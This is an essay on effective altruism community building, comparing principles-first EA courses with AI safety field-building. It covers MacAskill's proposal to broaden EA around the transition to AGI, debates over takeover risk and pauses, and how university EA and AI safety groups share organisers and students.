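Zabel (2023) argued in *EA and Longtermism* that recruiters who care most about existential risk should talk more about AI and biosecurity and less about EA. But she acknowledged that few people working full-time on existential risk in 2022 had entered the field through that message alone.

EA's large share of the existing workforce could mean that EA was unusually good at producing people who do useful work, or that hardly anyone had tried AI-focused community building. If 90 of every 100 introductory courses taught EA, about 90% of recruits would come from EA courses even if both kinds worked equally well. To compare the two approaches, we need to know how many recruits each produced per course or per dollar.

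The workforce has also changed since 2022. In early 2024, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, held more than 25 conversations, mostly with senior people working on catastrophic risks. In *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* (2024), he reported a big increase in the number of people working on AI safety. Some were newcomers, while others had moved from different work. Rethink Priorities, for example, had started an AI policy think tank.

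A recruit who was already doing valuable work adds less than a newcomer. In the model, someone who leaves a good job in global health for AI safety adds 1 − *w* for each year of work, because global health loses a year of work worth *w*. If *w* is 0.5, two such people add as much as one newcomer. A principles-first community that persuades its own members to switch can therefore look more productive than it is, and so can an AI course that recruits from EA groups.

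80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) covers 38 people who run leading AI safety organisations. Asked for the best ways to gain skills, they named BlueDot's courses most often, followed by the Talos Fellowship, MATS and fellowships at the Centre for the Governance of AI. None of these is a general EA course. But the question was about preparing for a job, and a student who took an EA course in first year and joined MATS three years later would have used both routes.

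80,000 Hours' *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* also gives some evidence about delay. Several respondents said that a BlueDot course or a fellowship can teach enough about AI for jobs outside technical research to applicants who are talented or have spent one to three years building a relevant skill. Three years is much too long an estimate of the delay for these people.

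Faster preparation doesn't necessarily favour the AI course, because someone who decides on AI safety after an EA course can take the same short training course. If preparation took two years less for everyone in the model, the break-even value of *w* with five years left until AGI would fall from 1.33 to 0.60, just as it would if AGI were two years further off. The AI course gains a larger advantage only if it attracts more people who already have the skills.

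A better survey would cover everyone who took an AI safety job in a given year, whether or not they had heard of EA. It would ask how they first became interested, which programmes they used, and what they would probably be doing otherwise. The EA Survey can't replace this, because it would probably miss an engineer who read about AI risk in a newspaper and went straight to a technical fellowship.

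### What happens to people afterwards?

EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis* reports that 37% of BlueDot's 2022 cohort work full-time in AI safety, the most impressive outcome figure for an AI course. It also estimates that training programmes spend $5,000 to $40,000 per career change, and that ARENA, a technical training programme, needs less individual support than MATS, which pairs participants with research mentors. EA Crux Project compiles other people's findings, so the reliability of these figures depends on the original studies.

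If 37 of every 100 participants in an AI safety course end up in the field, the course clearly attracts the right people, but some of them might have entered the field anyway, because applicants are often already hoping to work in AI safety. If 25 of the 37 would have found another way in, the course added 12. A programme that spends $10,000 for every participant who enters the field would then have spent about $31,000 for each person it added.

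Comparing BlueDot's 37% with the equivalent figure for a first-year EA course would confuse the effects of the courses with differences between their students. EA students start with more varied aims, and some go into global health or give money instead. They may also be younger, with years of study left. The EA course would therefore score lower even if it were equally good at changing people's plans.

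The principles-first side has some estimates of what would have happened otherwise, but they cover donations, not careers. Zach reported that people at CEA's conferences in 2025 made 151 pledges to give 10% of their income, along with 205 trial pledges. Giving What We Can estimates that each full pledge leads to $15,000 in extra high-impact giving over its lifetime. It counts a trial pledge as a tenth of a full one, so the total comes to about $2.6 million. Some of these people might have pledged elsewhere, and CEA hasn't worked out how much of the total it deserves credit for.

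A year earlier, Zach and Oscar had reported 203 pledges at 11 conferences and expected them to produce $9.8 million in lifetime donations, or about $48,000 each. The two estimates may cover different mixes of full and trial pledges, but the 2025 figure, which counts only additional giving, is far lower even for a full pledge. Estimates of career changes might shrink just as much if programmes counted only additional changes.

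Programmes with more good applicants than places could measure their effect on careers fairly cheaply. They could admit the strongest applicants as usual, choose among the borderline ones by lottery, and ask everyone in the lottery about their work two years later. Comparing the careers of those who got in with those who didn't would give a fair estimate of what the programme added for borderline applicants. If BlueDot and CEA both did this, and recorded which causes people went into and how soon, an organiser could replace most of the invented numbers in the model.

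## Can one movement do both?

Will MacAskill thinks EA should make it a major goal to help society through the arrival of AGI, rather than leave AI to the AI safety field or retreat to its original causes. He wants EA to treat that goal as much broader than AI safety. He presents this as a third way in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, published in October 2025 and based on a memo for that year's Meta Coordination Forum. The essay also describes two attitudes he kept meeting. Some people, many heavily involved in AI safety, saw EA as a legacy movement that could fade away without much loss. Others wanted it to concentrate again on global health, animal welfare and giving.

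### What MacAskill would add

MacAskill's list includes problems that would remain even if AI systems did what their owners wanted. 80,000 Hours also covers some of these, such as AI-enabled coups and gradual disempowerment. AI-driven persuasion could make it harder to work out what is true. Other questions are whether AI systems can be harmed, what rights they should have, and how to govern space. AI "character" concerns how AI systems should behave, including whether they should simply follow instructions or have virtues of their own. A 2026 interview, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, presents AI character as one of the most neglected influences on the future.

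He would keep the existing causes, and he offers rough targets for the new ones.

| Part of EA | Rough target |
|---|---|
| Course content | 30% or more on causes other than AI safety, biological risk, animal welfare and global health |
| Public debate online | About 50% on the transition to a world with AGI |
| Members' main work | About 15% outside the classic causes, rising to 30% or more |
| Members' future plans | 50% or more considering a move into the new areas within a few years |

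An organiser with a ten-session course would have to find at least three sessions for the new problems, which means cutting something else.

MacAskill thinks adding a person to these areas is generally worth more than adding one to technical AI safety or safety-related governance. He believes the AI problems outside technical safety and biological risk together matter at least as much as those two. AI safety already has fellowships that train newcomers, and some employers pay new technical researchers around $1 million a year including shares, so people have good reasons to enter without EA's help. Many of the other areas have almost no such route. He also thinks these areas particularly need people who care about scale and change their minds quickly.

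He admits that few organisations could yet employ these people. The situation reminds him of work on AI takeover around 2014, when a few people had to build the field before many others could join. Most recruits would therefore start in other careers and be ready to switch. Eli Rose of Open Philanthropy replied that it was open to funding more of these areas than it received applications for, so money may not be the main obstacle.

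Another reader drew the opposite conclusion from the lack of jobs. New fields offer little mentoring or feedback, so a newcomer can easily achieve nothing or push the field in a bad direction. The few people wise enough to avoid this would also be very useful in AI safety. The reader suspected that people in EA overrate speculative philosophy because they enjoy it.

This objection limits MacAskill's claim more than it refutes it. The first capable person to work on a neglected problem can be extremely valuable, but a tenth person with nobody to supervise them may not be. An organiser could teach everyone about the new problems and encourage only unusually independent students to start on them immediately.

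### If AI takeover is likely, does anything else matter?

Toby Ord argued that even a very high risk of AI takeover doesn't make preventing it the only thing worth doing. Suppose there is a 90% chance of takeover, and a 90% chance that a world which avoids it still wastes most of the future's value. The chance of a near-best future is then 10% × 10%, or 1%. MacAskill offered an example less favourable to this argument, in which the world after AGI loses only half its value for other reasons.

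| Example | Now | Takeover risk eliminated | Both losses halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 1% | 10% | 30% |
| MacAskill | 5% | 50% | 41% |

In MacAskill's example, eliminating takeover risk does more good than halving both losses, but halving both is probably much easier. The case for working only on takeover risk therefore depends on another assumption, for example, that a friendly superintelligence would solve the remaining problems.

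One reader who works on AI risk held roughly that view, expecting humans to lose control of events once superintelligence arrived, for good or ill. Work on democracy or AI character would then matter mostly if it made a friendly superintelligence more likely. If this is right, much of MacAskill's list belongs inside AI safety, and a separate community has less to add.

Wei Dai, another reader, doubted that anyone could solve some of these problems in time without pausing AI development for decades, because they depend on old philosophical questions such as what consciousness is. Dai worried that a movement built around solving them would give people careers and status that depended on their solutions, and that those people might then resist the conclusion that only a pause would help.

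MacAskill favours slowing down too, but thinks short delays bring much of the benefit. If the benefit grows with the logarithm of the delay, going from six months to a year helps as much as going from ten years to twenty, and is far easier to achieve. Dai replied that several problems may *all* need solving. Suppose there are four, and each has a 50% chance of being solved with no pause, 75% with a ten-year pause and 87.5% with a twenty-year pause. The chance of solving all four rises from 6% to 32% and then to 59%, so the second decade helps slightly more than the first. Nobody knows which model is more accurate. A course on these problems should therefore include the case for a pause, and organisers should avoid implying that every problem has a solution that a clever student could find.

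A researcher who works on gradual disempowerment didn't want a flood of EA recruits. They wouldn't press a button that doubled the number of people in these fields if all the newcomers leaned towards judging actions purely by their consequences, because they thought this outlook could miss how power moves from individuals to larger social structures. MacAskill replied that EA shouldn't be the only home for the work, but that almost nobody else was doing it. Another reader pointed out that AI ethicists outside EA had already been working on some of it, particularly AI and democracy. An EA group that takes up these subjects should invite those ethicists to speak.

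### When "principles-first" becomes an excuse

MacAskill strongly agrees with principles-first EA, but he worries that people use the phrase to defend the usual mix of causes. The principles require changing priorities when the evidence changes, and he thinks AI has changed the evidence a great deal. He would treat AI more as a set of predictions that affect every cause than as one cause. Someone working on global poverty, for instance, should ask how poor countries could share in the gains from AI.

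He thinks a movement can be neutral between causes without giving them equal attention. He compares this to Y Combinator, a start-up investor that will back a company in any industry but has recently backed mostly AI companies because it expects them to make the most money. By this standard, a conference could spend most of its time on AI and still be principles-first, provided the organisers would change the programme if they learned that something else mattered more.

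MacAskill worries that people use the principles as cover, based on conversations and online discussion. One reader asked for a prominent example, and MacAskill's essay doesn't give one. An updated count of the causes in CEA's conference programmes would show whether any new ones had appeared.

Nick Laing thought MacAskill put too much weight on new ideas. Laing said EA could also judge itself by what its members achieve, and pointed to progress against factory farming and the $310 million that GiveWell had raised in a year from donors other than Open Philanthropy. Ideas often take years to put into practice, so Laing was wary of moving experienced people to the next cause too soon. MacAskill replied that EA is about how to do the *most* good, and that movements often get stuck on old priorities. Both concerns can guide recruitment, since a student who hasn't chosen a field loses much less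 by considering a new problem than someone with ten years' experience in an old one.

In 2022, Claire Zabel advised recruiters to talk more about AI and less about EA. MacAskill argued that this advice might have been right at the time but that the movement had since gone too far. More surprisingly, Zabel agreed, and added that many of the people who had gone quiet in EA spaces still held EA values and were working hard on the problems themselves.

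MacAskill would also prioritize improving EA's culture over growing EA. In his simple model, the value EA produces is its culture and knowledge, *A*, multiplied by a function of its money and people. If that function has diminishing returns, 10% more money and people might add only 7% more value, while a 10% improvement in *A* would add 10%. The model doesn't account for the money or effort needed to improve *A*, and MacAskill, like Besceli, concedes that culture is hard to measure.

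His proposal also has a drawback for the EA brand. MacAskill thinks EA's communications staff play down its focus on AI and should stop, because EA will be controversial whatever they do. In 2026 Zach Robinson tried to persuade a journalist that EA wasn't an AI movement, which would be harder if EA devoted half its public debate to AGI. But if AI is what most leading members care about, the journalist would get a more accurate picture.

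### Dividing the work

Michelle Hutchinson liked MacAskill's vision but wasn't sure how it fitted with specialisation. She saw a lot of value in pursuing one hard goal at full speed, and preferred creating jobs devoted to EA's intellectual life over urging busy people to contribute more. Her reply suggests another way for the movement to do both, with separate organisations each doing one thing. Robinson's idea of a portfolio already allows for this.

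The division needn't be strict. Koehler (2025) argues in *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well* that her web team at 80,000 Hours should keep teaching EA ideas and encouraging readers to join the community, because both help AI go well. An AI-focused organisation can therefore send people to EA as well as recruit from it. This works only if someone keeps a good EA community running.

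The division is easiest to see at universities. Open Philanthropy's catastrophic-risk team used to fund many EA student groups as well as AI safety groups. In 2024 Open Philanthropy moved all its EA group funding to CEA but kept funding the AI safety groups itself. It stopped paying stipends to part-time undergraduate organisers of AI safety groups, but still covered expenses and supported graduate students and full-time staff. According to CEA's announcement, EA groups could apply to the old programme only until the end of that year.

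In July 2025 Open Philanthropy closed its own programme and passed the funding of most AI safety groups to Kairos, an organisation that builds the AI safety field. *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) announced a single Kairos programme that offers organisers both money and mentoring. EA organisers can apply to CEA for group support grants and for mentoring. A student who wants to start one group of each kind can now apply to staff who know that kind well, but a student who wants one group to do both jobs doesn't fit either organisation as neatly.

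### Do the two kinds of group compete?

MacAskill writes that AI safety groups are often displacing EA groups on campuses, and some evidence supports this. A 2023 post, *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB*, reported that at universities where substantial effort had gone into both, AI safety groups attracted more engagement, including from people with relevant skills. Its examples were Harvard and MIT, which are not typical universities. In the Netherlands, 291 students completed an introductory EA course in 2022 and 212 in 2023, according to a summary of a February 2024 EA Forum thread, and organisers there reported students moving towards AI safety. But FTX collapsed in November 2022, so AI safety groups may not have caused much of the 27% fall.

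One reader of MacAskill's essay had seen both kinds of group at university and found the AI safety group far more exciting. Its members discussed the ideas outside meetings and changed their career plans, while the EA group seemed to attract people who preferred talking. But people with EA values had led the AI safety group, at least at first, so it may have attracted some of the organisers the EA group needed.

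The two groups probably compete less for students. *AI safety university groups*, an early case for starting such groups, drew on several whose reading courses attracted dozens of participants, many of whom general EA outreach wouldn't have reached. In *AI safety university organizing*, which collects the views of organisers at 13 groups, one organiser recalls a physics professor who came to learn about reducing bias in her research and discovered a much larger subject. She might well have ignored a poster for a general EA group.

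Good organisers are much scarcer than students. *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders* (Chin and Rodskog, 2026) counts AI safety groups at only 37 of the top 100 US universities. To start one, a student has to learn about AI safety without a local group, find out that support exists, and take on a lot of work. Chin and Rodskog's Kairos-funded project looks for such students and helps them start groups.

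Many founders of AI safety groups have come through EA's networks. Chin founded the AI safety group at the University of Virginia, played a small part in reviving its EA group, and attended an EA conference in Washington. *Help re start AI safety at UPenn* thanks people met at EA conferences for urging its author to restart the group. Lucy and Josh, in *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, trace their group at the University of British Columbia to a three-day workshop where they met organisers from elsewhere. If EA's conferences shrank, AI safety groups would probably lose some future founders, though Chin and Rodskog's project could find replacements by searching LinkedIn and online communities.

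EA groups struggle to find organisers too. *Building a campus EA group in no time* includes advice for a student who is the only organiser left. *College EA Meetups Everywhere* asks for volunteers and only requires them to enter a name, time and date in a form and turn up. That is enough for a first meeting, but somebody still has to run a course afterwards. A campus with only one capable organiser can't split the work between two groups.

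### What should students prepare for?

MacAskill would like universities to have both effective altruism and AI safety groups, with shared events on preparing for AGI, and AI safety groups to cover more of the problems he considers neglected. He argues in part that if a typical 20-year-old member needs three years before contributing to AI safety, one who joined in 2025 would start in 2028, perhaps too late to help with the hardest technical work. Problems such as AI rights would still need people then.

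Later forecasts strengthen this argument. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to outperform the best human AI researchers in 2027, but a student who joins in late 2026 and needs three years to prepare won't be ready until late 2029. *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups* similarly warns that field-building is "on a deadline", because AI systems will take over alignment research. But it recommends that AI safety groups change how they use their resources now, while MacAskill wants more students to prepare for what comes afterwards.

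Three years may also be too long an estimate for the best students. Chin and Rodskog say it isn't unusual for top talent to go from vague interest to a full-time job in six to twelve months, though they are recruiting founders and so have reason to emphasise successes. An AI safety group could reasonably help its few fastest students into jobs immediately and teach the others about a wider set of problems.

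### Could existing EA groups do the AI work?

The organiser at EA NYC who criticised the 2023 working group preferred a third arrangement, in which funders pay established EA groups to run cause-specific programmes. CEA's events team already knew how to run conferences, so it would probably organise one on existential risk better than a new body could. Similarly, a regional EA group knows the local professionals and venues and has years of experience with newcomers, all of which a new AI safety group would have to build from nothing.

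Universities offer a precedent. *EA UW-Madison's Experience Incubating Cause-Specific Uni Groups* (maxg, 2023) describes how an EA group in Wisconsin helped set up groups for particular causes. CEA similarly created a position on its groups team to incubate an independent project supporting AI safety groups.

The argument is strong for work that depends on local contacts and practical experience, and weaker for teaching. A local EA group could easily lack AI expertise, as CEA's events team did. Some engineers and officials will also avoid anything run by an EA group. A sensible compromise is for the EA group to start the AI programme, find someone with technical knowledge to lead it, and let it become independent if the programme's members want that. The EA group then has to accept that it may lose the programme just as it succeeds.

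### Recruits who disagree about AI

A reader of Reardon's 2026 post described a problem that even a well-run group with plenty of organisers faces. Half the potential audience thinks AI is clearly the biggest thing happening and the other half thinks it is clearly overhyped, so it is hard to design a course that both will love. The reader thought this had been easier when AI seemed less urgent, because people interested in AI had more patience for sessions on animals and global poverty. Now those sessions could feel like a waste of their time.

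Reardon found the question strange. Reardon saw EA as a place where people form their worldviews by comparing different ones, and thought organisers shouldn't start by treating two worldviews as fixed and trying to satisfy both. Reardon also thought many people who want to do good reject the idea of transformative AI for reasons they would regret on reflection, and knew of no better place to correct such mistakes than the best parts of EA. Another reader said EA needs disagreement, since people who all agree on the best thing to do should just do it.

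The first reader accepted that an organiser could hold a session on why people disagree about AI, and expected some students to change their minds. But students will still disagree after hearing both sides, and half of them may lose interest once the discussion turns to concrete questions such as how to regulate AI companies.

In reply to MacAskill, Chris Leong suggested a partial solution, splitting the introductory course into two versions that each include some of the other's material. A group could start with a few joint sessions on the principles and the evidence about AI, let students choose a version, and reunite them at the end to debate what they had learned. This needs more organisers than a single course, so a small group might manage only the joint sessions.

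Reardon's reply also depends on organisers taking the disagreement seriously. Another commenter doubted that a community could both trust its tools more than its conclusions and treat AI safety as a settled conclusion. A student who doubts that AI will transform the world will soon notice if the organiser sees this only as an error to correct. Another student may accept that AI is advancing very quickly but question whether students can do anything useful about it, or whether it should come before malaria. A principles-first group has a good reason to exist if it can examine these doubts properly, and if its AI enthusiasts sometimes become less certain as a result.
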